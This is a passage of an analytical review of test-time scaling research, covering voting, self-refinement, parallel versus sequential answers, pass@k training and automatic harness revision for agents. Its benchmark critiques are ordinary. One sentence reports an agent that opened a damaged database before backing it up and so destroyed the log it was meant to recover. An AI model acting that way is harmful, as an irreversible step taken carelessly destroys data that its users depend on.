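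A limit of 1,024 tokens per call also favoured voting. A vote still works if some of its answers are cut off, but a method that returns a single answer fails if that answer is unfinished. On MATH-500, the limit cut off 10% or more of the answers from single-answer methods. When Mirzaei kept only the questions that every method had finished, two results reversed or became significant. Best-of-N at 7B went from 2.4 points behind the baseline to 2.7 ahead (p = 0.024), and Plan-and-Solve at 3B was 8.5 points ahead (p = 0.018). Self-Refine at 7B was still 4.5 points behind, though no longer significantly. The remaining questions are easier than average, so neither analysis is clearly right.

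Mathematics also suits voting because a program can check whether two answers are the same. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where drafts can't be put to a majority vote and the alternative to refining one may be to pick one arbitrarily.

### Eight refined answers against eight votes

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with refinement. The system draws eight answers, refines each over four rounds and takes a majority vote. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticizes the result and corrects it. The table gives the scores on MATH-500 and the extra computation that refinement used, averaged over five mathematics tests. One TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

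| Model | Greedy answer | Vote over eight | Eight refined, then vote | Extra TFLOPs over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2% | 29.4% | 58.0% | 728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 49.8% | 56.2% | 3,257 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.8% | 59.2% | 65.8% | 2,184 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 2,624 |

Both methods start with eight answers, but refinement makes more calls. It adds three calls per round to each answer, so four rounds bring the total to 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls, compared with eight for the vote. Bilal and colleagues don't give numbers for total computation, but their table of differences allows an estimate. If eight sampled answers take eight times as much computation as one greedy answer, refinement used about six times as much as the vote on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 21 to 34 times as much on the other models.

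To account for refinement's extra computation, Bilal and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy by the computation added. Compared with the vote, refinement gained 17.1 points per thousand extra TFLOPs on the smallest model and 1.4 to 3.4 on the three larger ones. But any method that scores higher while using more computation gets a positive number on this measure, including extra votes. By the same calculation, moving from one greedy answer to eight votes gained 5.8 to 21.5 points per thousand TFLOPs on the three larger models, several times the rate for refinement. This doesn't show that more votes would beat refinement, because later votes add less than the first few. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a vote that used as much computation as refinement.

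The AIME results add little, because a single question is worth 3.3 points. Across four models and two years' exams, refinement solved at most three more questions than voting. On the 2025 exam, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved two questions (6.7%) with voting and five (16.7%) with refinement, but its greedy answers had already solved four.

### The same group at equal computation

In October 2026, largely the same group published *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), which compared methods at the same number of operations per question. With 200 TFLOPs, enough for about 25 answers, a plain majority vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.2% on MATH-500. The August system had scored 81.6% with the same model. If the August figures are also per question, as seems likely, its extra computation alone was about 13 times that amount. The prompts and length limits may have differed,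 so the 1.6-point difference means little. But the August system's gain over a majority vote of eight answers gives no reason to prefer refinement to sampling more answers.

The October paper also proposes a way to divide computation between revising solutions and sampling new ones. The model revises a solution with greedy decoding and a fixed prompt. If a revision reproduces the solution exactly, every later revision would do the same, so the system keeps that answer as one vote and samples a new solution. With 800 TFLOPs, this method tied with plain voting on MATH-500, at 84.6%, and matched it within the noise on two other tests. Voting was ahead by up to 7.3 points on OlympiadBench and the 2025 AIME. Most of the method's improvement came from the new solutions, which added 3.0 to 6.0 points, while revising the initial ones added at most 2.5.

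Whether revision was worthwhile depended on how often it corrected wrong answers and how often it made right ones wrong. On MATH-500, it corrected 663 answers and spoiled 357. On a set of logic and spatial puzzles from LiveBench, plain voting beat revision with every model tested, by up to 20.4 points.

In two settings with the model Gemma-4-E4B, revision beat voting by 7.0 and 14.5 points without any sign of better reasoning. The model put its result in the box that the grader checked in only 37% to 41% of first answers, compared with 98% to 100% of revised answers.

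The same thing may explain the largest gain in the August study, where Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% with voting to 58.0% with refinement. Its greedy score of 26.2% is suspiciously low, since Mirzaei measured 47.3% for the instruction-trained model of that size on 150 of the same questions. Bilal and colleagues name the model without "Instruct", so they may have used the base version, which is more likely to give answers in a form the grader can't read. Refinement still reached 55.6% when they removed the critique step, so 26 of the 29 points gained didn't depend on an explicit search for errors. The number of first answers the grader failed to read would settle the question, but they don't report it. The gains of 2.6 to 6.6 points on the other three models need another explanation, and extra computation is the obvious candidate.

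### Parallel and sequential answers

Two further studies disagree about whether a model should write several answers independently (in parallel) or build each new answer on the last (in sequence). Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found that sequential answers did better in 43 of 45 comparisons on the AIME and GPQA Diamond. With six answers each, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on the 2025 AIME in sequence and 30.0% in parallel. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that parallel answers did better on the 2025 AIME and on LiveCodeBench.

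Sharma and Chopra matched the limit on tokens rather than the number used, although they describe their budgets as exactly matched. Each answer, parallel or sequential, could have up to 4,096 tokens, so six parallel answers and six sequential steps had the same total limit of 24,576. But if a problem takes 10,000 tokens to solve, none of the parallel answers could finish it, while the second sequential step starts with "Wait, continue your analysis" and can carry on from where the first stopped. The study may therefore have measured the benefit of having enough tokens to finish. The results fit this explanation. The two Qwen3 models gained 17 to 47 points on the AIME from working in sequence, while Kimi-K2 gained at most 2.5 on GPQA. Sharma and Chopra don't say how many answers hit the limit.

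In one comparison, Qwen3-30B had to use its whole token budget on GPQA Diamond. Working in sequence scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher than working in parallel at total budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The two methods were properly matched on output tokens, but the parallel answers still had to be short.

Some of the reported figures also conflict. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2024 AIME with six answers, the main results give 66.7% for sequential answers and 56.7% for parallel ones. In the comparison of voting methods for the same setting, the sequential answers score at most 56.7% under any method, which would only tie with the parallel answers.

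Gu and colleagues let each answer run to its natural end, within a total context of about 32,000 tokens for the open models. In their sequential condition, the model was then given its finished answer, usually without the reasoning behind it, and answered again. "Sequential" therefore means reconsidering a finished answer in their study but continuing a line of thought in the other, so both results could be right.

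They tested three explanations for why parallel answers did better:

- The vote helps the parallel answers. Voting over the sequential answers as well brought no gain in mathematics. Selecting among programs with tests narrowed the gap in coding but didn't close it.
- Long inputs confuse the model. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a programming question left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged, at 61% to 63%.
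- The model stops exploring once it has seen an earlier answer. Later answers were more alike than parallel ones, and the model wrote less reasoning for them.

The third explanation has the best support. On one AIME question, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer, 147, in its seventh and eighth attempts, with almost the same wording. Verma's small coding models behaved similarly when given their failed programs.

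Gu and colleagues matched the number of answers, which puts the sequential method at a disadvantage if the constraint is tokens. By the later rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash had all its previous answers in context and was writing fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning per programming question, so eight sequential answers used fewer output tokens than eight parallel ones. Parallel answers might still do better at equal output tokens, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

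### What counts as cost

These studies disagree partly because they measure cost in different units. Suppose a question is 100 tokens long and every answer, critique and revision is 500. Self-Refine with three rounds makes seven calls, and each call rereads the whole conversation so far. In total, it generates 3,500 tokens and reads 11,200. One independent answer generates 500 tokens and reads 100. The table shows how many independent answers fit in the same budget.

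| Unit of cost | Independent answers for the price of one Self-Refine run |
|---|---|
| Final answers | 1 |
| Model calls | 7 |
| Output tokens | 7 |
| All tokens, weighted equally | 24.5 |
| Money, if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens | 11 |

Bilal and colleagues used the unit in the first row for their August comparison of eight refined answers with eight plain ones. This unit makes refinement's compute use look as small as possible. Mirzaei counted output tokens, which include the critiques and revisions but not the text the model rereads. Mirzaei later calculated the input for Best-of-N, whose final step reads all eight solutions. Best-of-N read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling. Counting all tokens increased Best-of-N's deficit on MATH-500 at 3B from 14.1 points to 16.8, and left the 7B results too close to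 tell which method did better.

Counting arithmetic operations, as the October study does, is close to counting all tokens, because a model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token it reads or writes. Measuring cost in money gives a result between counting only output tokens and counting all tokens, because providers usually charge less for input. Many also discount text the model has recently processed, which would bring the last row closer to seven.

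Waiting time is harder to put in the table because it depends on the hardware. Independent answers can be generated at the same time, so with enough processors a vote over 100 answers takes about as long as the slowest of them. Self-Refine's seven calls must run one after another. A user who cares only about speed and has plenty of hardware has even more reason to prefer sampling.

With limited hardware, the adaptive method can instead be faster than voting. In the October study, the system ran a few answers at once and started each new one when another finished. On a single graphics processor, plain voting took a median of 176.5 seconds per question on part of MATH-500, while the adaptive method took 78.5 seconds with the same accuracy and about the same number of operations. Part of the time saved comes from revising existing text, because a model can check a block of tokens in one step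 but needs a step for each token it generates. Confirming an unchanged 512-token solution takes 17 steps in blocks of 32, compared with 513 to write it out again. Both take nearly the same number of operations, so checking saves time but not computation. When Bilal and colleagues instead limited both methods to 8,000 steps per question, the methods again tied in accuracy on MATH-500, but voting used less than half as many operations.

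## Training for many attempts, for revision or for the first answer

Self-Refine, debate and majority voting all leave a model's weights unchanged. Developers can also train a model to revise its answers, and this training usually improves the first answers too. If a report gives only the first-answer score before training and the revised-answer score after it, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from revision.

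### Four measurements

Separating the two effects requires measuring the accuracy of first answers and of refined answers, both before and after training. The figures below are invented.

| | First answer | Refined answer | Refinement gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| After training | 48% | 50% | 2 points |

A report that refinement training raised accuracy from 40% to 50% would be accurate, but most readers would credit refinement with all 10 points, when 8 of them come from better first answers. Refinement adds 2 points after training, compared with 6 before. Someone who was already refining the old model's answers would see a rise of 4 points, from 46% to 50%.

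The refinement gain can shrink even if the model hasn't become worse at revising. Suppose that before training it corrected 15% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. If 40% of its first answers were right, revision gained 9 points and lost 3, for the net gain of 6 in the table. If training raises first-answer accuracy to 48% and both rates stay the same, the refinement gain falls to 4.2 points, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. Only the further drop to 2 points needs another explanation, such as the remaining errors being harder to fix.

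In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-2507 on competitive programming and reported scores for its first and refined answers, before and after training. For refined answers, the model could write up to 16 programs per problem and saw the public test results after each one. The last program was scored on hidden tests. On 167 LiveCodeBench problems, training raised the first-answer score from 62.7% to 70.4% and the refined score from 71.3% to 76.0%. The gain from refinement fell from 8.6 points to 5.6, although the training was designed to teach revision.

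Practice at revision may have improved the first answers. When Fu and colleagues trained the model on the problems alone, without examples of its own programs to revise, only 67.0% of its first answers were correct. That version also had about half as many training examples, which could explain part of the difference.

With training, the average response during refinement also grew from about 10,300 tokens to 17,600. The number of rounds fell only slightly, so a refined answer took about 59% more tokens than before. Sampling could also have produced much of the remaining refinement gain. Drawing 16 independent programs from the trained model and picking one that passed the public tests scored 74.1%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points.

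Training can instead mainly improve a model's revisions. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, three rounds of revision to generated images added 2 points after supervised training and 11 after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the share of edits that repaired an image rose from 11% to 38%, and the share of correct images that the model damaged fell from 20% to 10%.

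### Three training sets of equal size

The best training for first answers may not be the best for refined ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to Refine* with a method in which the model writes four candidate solutions, reads them and then writes a refined answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate larger models, using three sets of 20,000 examples built from the same questions. One set contained only direct solutions, one contained only refinements of four candidates, and one was half of each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

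| Training set | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, refined | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 15.6 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Direct solving | 38.3 | 44.3 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Refinement | 26.4 | 45.0 | 23.5 | 30.0 |
| Mixed | 37.5 | 51.5 | 29.0 | 36.5 |

Training on direct solving gave the best pass@1 on both exams, and training on the mixed set gave the best refined answers. Training on refinement alone produced the largest refinement gain on the 2024 exam, 18.6 points, but its refined answers still scored below the mixed model's because its first answers were much worse. A large refinement gain can therefore just reflect weak first answers.

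Training on the mixed set lowered pass@1 by less than a point on each exam. With 30 questions and 32 runs, a difference that small could easily be noise, so a developer who wanted both scores to be high would have little reason to train on direct solutions alone.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model on a mixed set of 368,000 examples. On the 2024 AIME, its first answers then scored 50.1% and its refined answers 66.0%. A majority vote over five responses, the number refinement uses, scored 60.7%, so voting would have provided 10.6 of the 15.9 points gained. Wang and colleagues define the "Refinement Gap" as refined accuracy minus the accuracy of a vote over the four candidates, a stricter measure than the refinement gain. Over five mathematics tests, refinement beat the five-response vote by 2.5 points.

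That comparison is also fair in token use. On the 2024 AIME, the refining response averaged about 8,900 tokens, compared with 13,200 for an ordinary answer. The model also had to read the four candidates' final write-ups, but only those, and they totaled fewer than 4,000 tokens.

When all four candidate answers to a 2024 AIME question were wrong, the refined answer was still right 5.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that refinement can do more than select among candidates. A vote among four wrong candidates can't produce a right answer, but a fifth independent attempt sometimes would, and they don't report how often.

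### Checking before revising

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained to revise every answer soon gave the same answer both times. In the paper's method, the model judges its first answer and writes a new one only if it finds the first one wrong. Training rewards correct answers and correct judgments separately, checking both against an answer key. The model has no answer key at test time, so it relies on its own judgment to decide whether to revise.

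On MATH-500, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's first answers from 53.2% to 62.2% and that of its final answers from 52.4% to 65.2%. The gain from revision therefore rose from −0.8 to +3.0 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single answer raised first-answer accuracy to 61.6%, so it achieved nearly all of the first-answer improvement without training in revision.

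Training changed the model's judgments of its own answers far more than its accuracy. Before training, the model recognized only 4.4% of its wrong answers, which fits Mirzaei's finding that the same model approved all 300 of its first answers. After training, it recognized 65.8% of its wrong answers and wrongly rejected 8.8% of its right ones. At those rates, it would revise about 30% of its answers, and the errors it caught would make up about 25% of all its answers. Since accuracy rose by only 3 points, it must have fixed between 12% and 34% of the errors it caught. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 was limited mainly by its ability to diagnose faulty programs, but this small model, after training, had more trouble producing a better answer than recognizing a wrong one.

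Jiang and colleagues also compared self-correction with drawing more samples. A vote over eight starting solutions, each with one chance to be revised, beat a vote over 32 independent samples. The independent vote may have used 64 samples, because they define the method as drawing 2K samples and then give K as 32. The eight starting solutions also required eight judgments and two or three revisions, or about 18 pieces of text in total, so self-correction probably took less computation than even a 32-sample vote. The result comes from one small model on one test, but it suggests that Mirzaei's negative results for self-inspection don't extend to models trained to do it.

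### Refining at test time, with and without new weights

*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of recursive self-improvement at test time, combines two methods that can also work separately.

The prompting method shows the model its last solution as "a previous attempt", without indicating whether it is right, and asks it to solve the problem independently. The model does this ten times, and only its last answer is scored. On two competitions, this prompt raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 53.8% to 63.6%, compared with 60.4% when the prompt told the model to check and correct its previous solution.

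The weight-updating method trains the model on the test questions, without their answers. A frozen copy of the original model is given an earlier solution and predicts each next token. The model being trained is given only the question and learns to match those predictions, so its first answer moves towards what the original would have written on a second try. A similar step trains the model's refinements.

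The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics competitions from 2025 and 2026. "Final" means after ten refinements.

| Model | First, old weights | Final, old weights | First, new weights | Final, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 72.2 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 13.9 points, measured from the first column to the last. Prompting alone accounts for 6.6 of these points, and the new weights add the other 7.3.

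Wu and colleagues conclude that the updated models also refine more effectively. The refinement gain rose for the smallest model (4.9 to 8.5 points) and the largest (6.2 to 8.1), but fell for the 4-billion-parameter model (8.6 to 7.7). These changes may be partly noise. Wu and colleagues describe the scores as averages over 12 samples, yet each of the 15 competition scores behind the last column corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. This would be very unlikely if they were averages, so the final scores may come from single runs.

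For Qwen3-4B on two of the competitions, the prompting method overtook a ten-sample majority vote at its fifth attempt, with 68.6% fewer tokens. Five attempts therefore used about as many tokens as three independent answers, so each revision was roughly half as long as a fresh answer. With similar numbers of tokens, prompting was 2.1 points ahead. Gu and colleagues had found parallel answers better than sequential ones, but they matched the number of answers rather than the number of tokens.

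The prompting method needs no adaptation, so its comparison leaves out only the text the model rereads, which averages under 1,000 tokens per attempt. For the combined method, the "same test-time scaling budget" also includes only the tokens generated while answering. Wu and colleagues report the tokens and time used for adaptation separately, per update. On the 2026 AIME, one update of Qwen3-4B took 0.95 million tokens and 8.5 minutes on four graphics processors. The full 100 updates therefore took about 95 million tokens and 14 hours for an exam with 30 questions, or 3.2 million tokens per question. That is enough for at least 81 more answers per question at the maximum length.

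The omission doesn't favour the combined method over its main rival, which also trains on the test questions and used 12 times as many tokens per update. It matters more in a comparison with the unadapted model. On the 2026 AIME, a vote over 64 answers from the original Qwen3-4B scored 80.0%, one question fewer than the combined method's 83.3%. After adaptation, the 64-answer vote still scored 80.0%. It got two of the six questions that it had previously missed, so it must have missed two that it had previously got right.

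Adapting the model would be easier to justify if the new weights also helped with later questions. After it was adapted to the 2026 AIME, its first-answer scores on three other competitions rose by 2.4 points on average.

### Training on pass@k

Ordinary RLVR trains for pass@1 and can reduce coverage. An alternative is to make pass@k itself the training objective. The gradient then weights each problem by the slope of pass@k at its success rate p,

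k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

With k = 10, a problem with p = 0.10 has a weight of 10 × 0.9^9, or 3.87. For p = 0.86, the weight is 10 × 0.14^9, or about 0.0000002. The harder problem counts almost 19 million times as much, whereas in pass@1 training both have a weight of 1.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) showed how to estimate this gradient from a group of n attempts, of which c are correct. Each correct attempt gets a reward of k/n. Each wrong attempt gets k/n multiplied by the chance that k − 1 of the other attempts, picked at random, include a correct one. With eight attempts and k = 4, a single correct attempt gets 0.5 and each of the seven wrong ones gets 0.21. If five attempts are correct, any four must include a correct one, so all eight get 0.5 and the problem provides no training signal.

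They trained two models with k = 1 (ordinary training) and with k = 8. The table gives accuracy in percent on problems not used in training.

| Model and test | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@16, trained with k = 1 | pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
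| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 (easy) | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 (easy) | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and programming, training with k = 8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4 points. It raised both scores by a large margin on the easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract pattern tasks that these models rarely solved.

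### How pass@10 can rise while pass@1 falls

Training for pass@k can lower pass@1, even though both scores rise with p on any single problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss to the parameters that problems share. An update that helps with one problem can hurt another, and training for pass@k changes how much each problem counts.

Their toy model chooses between two answers on each of two problems. It can barely tell the problems apart, but they have opposite solutions, so getting better at one makes it worse at the other. It starts with a success rate of 86% on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one, for a pass@1 of 48% and a pass@10 of 83%. Because of the weights above, a training step on pass@10 depends almost entirely on the hard problem. The step raises the success rate on the hard problem to about 21% and lowers it on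 the easy one to about 72%. Pass@10 rises to 95%, since ten attempts still almost always solve the easy problem, but pass@1 drops to 46%.

To state the general condition, Barakat and colleagues give each problem an agreement score, a. It is the inner product of the problem's own pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all problems. If a is positive, a small update that improves the problem also tends to raise average pass@1, and if a is negative, the update tends to lower it. The pass@k and pass@1 gradients conflict when

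the average of k(1 − p)^(k − 1) · a over all problems is below zero.

The unweighted average of a can't be negative, so pass@k and pass@1 can conflict only if some problems have negative scores and the weights favour those problems. If the hard problems agree with the rest, training on pass@k also raises pass@1, but if they disagree, a larger k makes a conflict more likely. This condition applies to one small training step, and both p and a change during training.

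Barakat and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 in five runs. After 500 steps, pass@8 on held-out MATH problems had risen from 83.8% to 85.5%, and pass@1 had fallen from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine of the angle between the pass@8 and pass@1 gradients fell from +0.03 to −0.25, so by the end they pointed in partly opposite directions, as the theory requires.

### Remedies

Walder and Karkhanis tested the simplest remedy, changing k during training. They used k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then k = 1. The resulting model scored higher at every pass@k above pass@1 than a model trained with k = 1 throughout, and its pass@1 was no lower. Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the weights, giving less weight to problems with negative agreement scores, or blocking updates that would lower pass@1, but they haven't tested any of these.

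A large k can also slow training. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that progress on maze puzzles slowed as k rose from 4 to 16, because larger values of k produce smaller advantages and so smaller updates. Raising the learning rate solved this and made training with k = 8 faster than with k = 4.

As in ordinary RLVR, a model trained on pass@k learns nothing from a problem until an attempt succeeds. *POPE* (2026) tried this objective on a mix of problems the model could already solve and harder ones it couldn't. According to Barakat and colleagues, the objective did not stop the easier problems from holding back progress on the harder ones.

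## Comparing agent systems that run on different budgets

Developers can also improve the harness around a model without changing the model's weights. In 2026, several groups had models do this work. In harness evolution, a "meta agent" reads the records of another agent's attempts at a set of tasks, edits the harness and has the agent try the tasks again, for several rounds. Each round gives the agent another attempt at every task, so part of any improvement may come from the extra attempts.

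In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a better harness from that of extra attempts. They objected that no earlier study had compared harness evolution with simple repeated attempts on the same budget. They also objected that earlier studies had used a benchmark's tests to search for a better harness, then reported the harness's score on the same benchmark.

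### Four ways to use five attempts

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line, such as compiling old software or recovering a damaged database. Automatic tests check the result. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on these tasks with a budget of five attempts per task, which they divided in four ways:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts.
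- Sequential refinement gives each attempt after the first a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution runs all the tasks once per round, and the meta agent revises one shared harness between rounds.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task after every attempt at it.

All four started from the same minimal harness, which gave the model a command line but no other tools, stored skills or memory. Harness evolution used an existing system, Agentic Harness Engineering, without its search for harnesses that other people had already tuned to the benchmark. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also means the system did not run as its designers intended.

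The budget counts attempts, which is a coarse measure of work. One attempt could take up to 300 model turns, and the count leaves out editing the harness. Wang and colleagues argue that editing takes little work compared with a new attempt, and that counting it would only make harness evolution look worse.

### When the agent has no tests

In the first experiment, the agents had no access to the tests. With parallel sampling, the model chose the best of its five attempts. The sequential methods returned the last attempt, and harness evolution used the last harness. The scores are percentages averaged over two runs.

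| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Each task counts for 1.1 points in a run, so these gaps amount to very few tasks. Parallel sampling beat a single attempt by 4.1 points, or fewer than four tasks per model. It beat harness scaling by half a task, and the evolved harness trailed the original by less than one task. The largest drop was on GPT-5.4, which solved five fewer tasks with the evolved harness than with the original.

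If every task had a 70% success rate, chance alone would give the difference between two averages in the last column a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the noise smaller. Parallel sampling improved all three models by 3.5 to 4.8 points, so its advantage over a single attempt is probably real. The order of the other methods is much less certain.

Using the tests to choose among five attempts gave an average of 82.0%, so even with parallel sampling, the model's own choice achieved less than a third of the possible gain. A majority vote can't help much with tasks like these, because two correct solutions may consist of quite different files and commands.

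### A pass@1 that equals pass@5

In the second experiment, the agents received the test results after each attempt, and the same tests could be used to select the final answer. The table gives the averages for the three models with five attempts, followed by a later run of Claude Opus 4.6 with ten attempts.

| Method | "Pass@1", five attempts | Pass@5 | "Pass@1", ten attempts (Claude) | Pass@10 (Claude) |
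|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.6 | – | 68.5 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 82.0 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 93.1 |
| Harness evolution | 69.7 | 79.0 | 73.6 | 86.5 |
| Harness scaling | 75.5 | 85.6 | 90.5 | 94.4 |

Parallel sampling has the same pass@1 and pass@5 because of oracle selection, which uses the tests to pick a correct attempt whenever there is one among the five. Both scores therefore measure how often at least one of the five attempts is correct. Calling the result pass@1 is defensible because the system submits one answer, but the model's standalone accuracy is still about 67.6%, and selection adds the other 14.4 points.

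The label also conflicts with the paper's appendix, which defines pass@1 as the average result over all attempts. By that definition, parallel sampling would score about the same as a single attempt. The figure for sequential refinement seems to measure something different, probably the accuracy of the last attempt, which can fail after an earlier one has passed. If the system returned any attempt that passed, refinement's pass@1 would equal its pass@5 too, but it is 10 points lower.

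Harness evolution's pass@1 of 69.7% is close to standalone accuracy because it measures single attempts with the harness that did best in the search. The comparable baseline is 67.6%, for single attempts with the original harness, so the evolved harness gained 2.1 points, or about two tasks. Parallel sampling's 82.0% is not comparable because it takes the best of five attempts.

Pass@5 compares the methods more evenly because it counts any success in five attempts for each. Harness evolution scored lowest, at 79.0%, so trying each task with several versions of the harness solved slightly fewer tasks than making five attempts with the original. Most of the gap came from GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 did better with the changing harness (89.3%) than with parallel sampling (87.1%).

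Sequential refinement scored highest, at 87.1%. It beat parallel sampling on all three models, by 3.5 to 6.2 points, so seeing the test results made later attempts more likely to succeed than attempts made from scratch. Verma found no such benefit in small coding models. The larger models here may be better at using test results, and an agent that works at a command line can also investigate a failure before trying again.

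Wang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of automatic harness revision do worse than simple test-time scaling. For harness scaling, the results fit "no better" more closely than "worse". It trailed refinement by 1.5 points at pass@5 and led by 1.3 points with ten attempts, and each difference is about one task. Even the same measurement, GPT-5.4 mini with the original harness, gave 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other.

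Harness scaling and refinement scored alike because many of the harness edits were notes about a particular failure, and a summary of the previous attempt could have contained the same information. In one task, the agent opened a damaged database before backing it up, which destroyed the log it was supposed to recover. The next version of the harness added an instruction to copy the files first, and the agent then succeeded. In another task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset and joined two fields that it should have counted separately. The revised prompt contained the correct rule and several facts about that dataset.

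### Testing the harness on new tasks

One possible advantage of an evolved harness over extra attempts is that people could reuse it on tasks that have no tests. To check this, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final score.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
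| Original | 63.3% | 72.1% | 54.4% | 63.2% |
| Evolved | 64.5% | 72.1% | 53.0% | 63.2% |

The average gain was zero. With twice as many rounds, Claude scored 63.0% with the evolved harness, slightly below its score with the original harness. These results provide no evidence that the evolved harness works better on new tasks.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, though. Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so the changes for Claude and GPT-5.4 mini each correspond to about one attempt. The choice of harness was also unreliable. A single run of 10 tasks can only produce scores in steps of 10 points, so which of five similar harnesses scored highest could easily be due to chance.

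Wang and colleagues see a sharp contrast between these results and the gains on tasks used in the search, and they attribute this contrast to overfitting. The contrast is weaker in standalone accuracy, because the evolved harness had gained only about two points on its search tasks, so there was little improvement to lose. The much larger rise to 79.0% was in pass@5, and giving an agent five attempts doesn't produce anything that a developer can carry over to the next task.

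### Games where revising the harness helped

Terminal-Bench may also be a poor benchmark for finding better harnesses. Most of its solvable tasks require only a command line and a short prompt, and the remaining failures may depend on what the model knows. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested harness scaling on long games, where an agent has to learn unfamiliar rules and gets frequent feedback.

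ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. The score for a completed level is

(human actions / agent actions)²,

with a cap of 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 1.4 times as many gets 51%. Later levels count for more in the score for each game.

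Each system could take up to 2,000 actions in each of the 25 public games. The fixed harness was a stripped-down version of VISTA, a program designed for these games. A second version let the agent keep and revise written notes, and a third also let it write its own skills, tools and automatic rules.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8, score | Claude, levels per game | GPT-5.6 Terra, score | Terra, levels per game |
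|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 4.5 | 21.1 | 3.5 |
| Revisable notes | 59.3 | 5.4 | 25.9 | 4.6 |
| Notes, skills and tools | 77.5 | 6.2 | 38.2 | 4.8 |

The full version raised the score by about 80% for both models. With Claude, it did better than the fixed harness on 19 games, worse on four and the same on two. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, so the evidence is much stronger than on Terminal-Bench. But the number of levels completed rose by less than 40%, with an average of 7.3 levels available per game. The rest of the increase in score came from using fewer actions, an effect magnified by the square in the formula, and from the extra weight on later levels.

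The clearest example is the game tr87. With notes alone, GPT-5.6 Terra completed one of its six levels in 1,415 actions. It had misread the size of the symbols and was trying combinations one after another. In the full version, it wrote a small program to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions.

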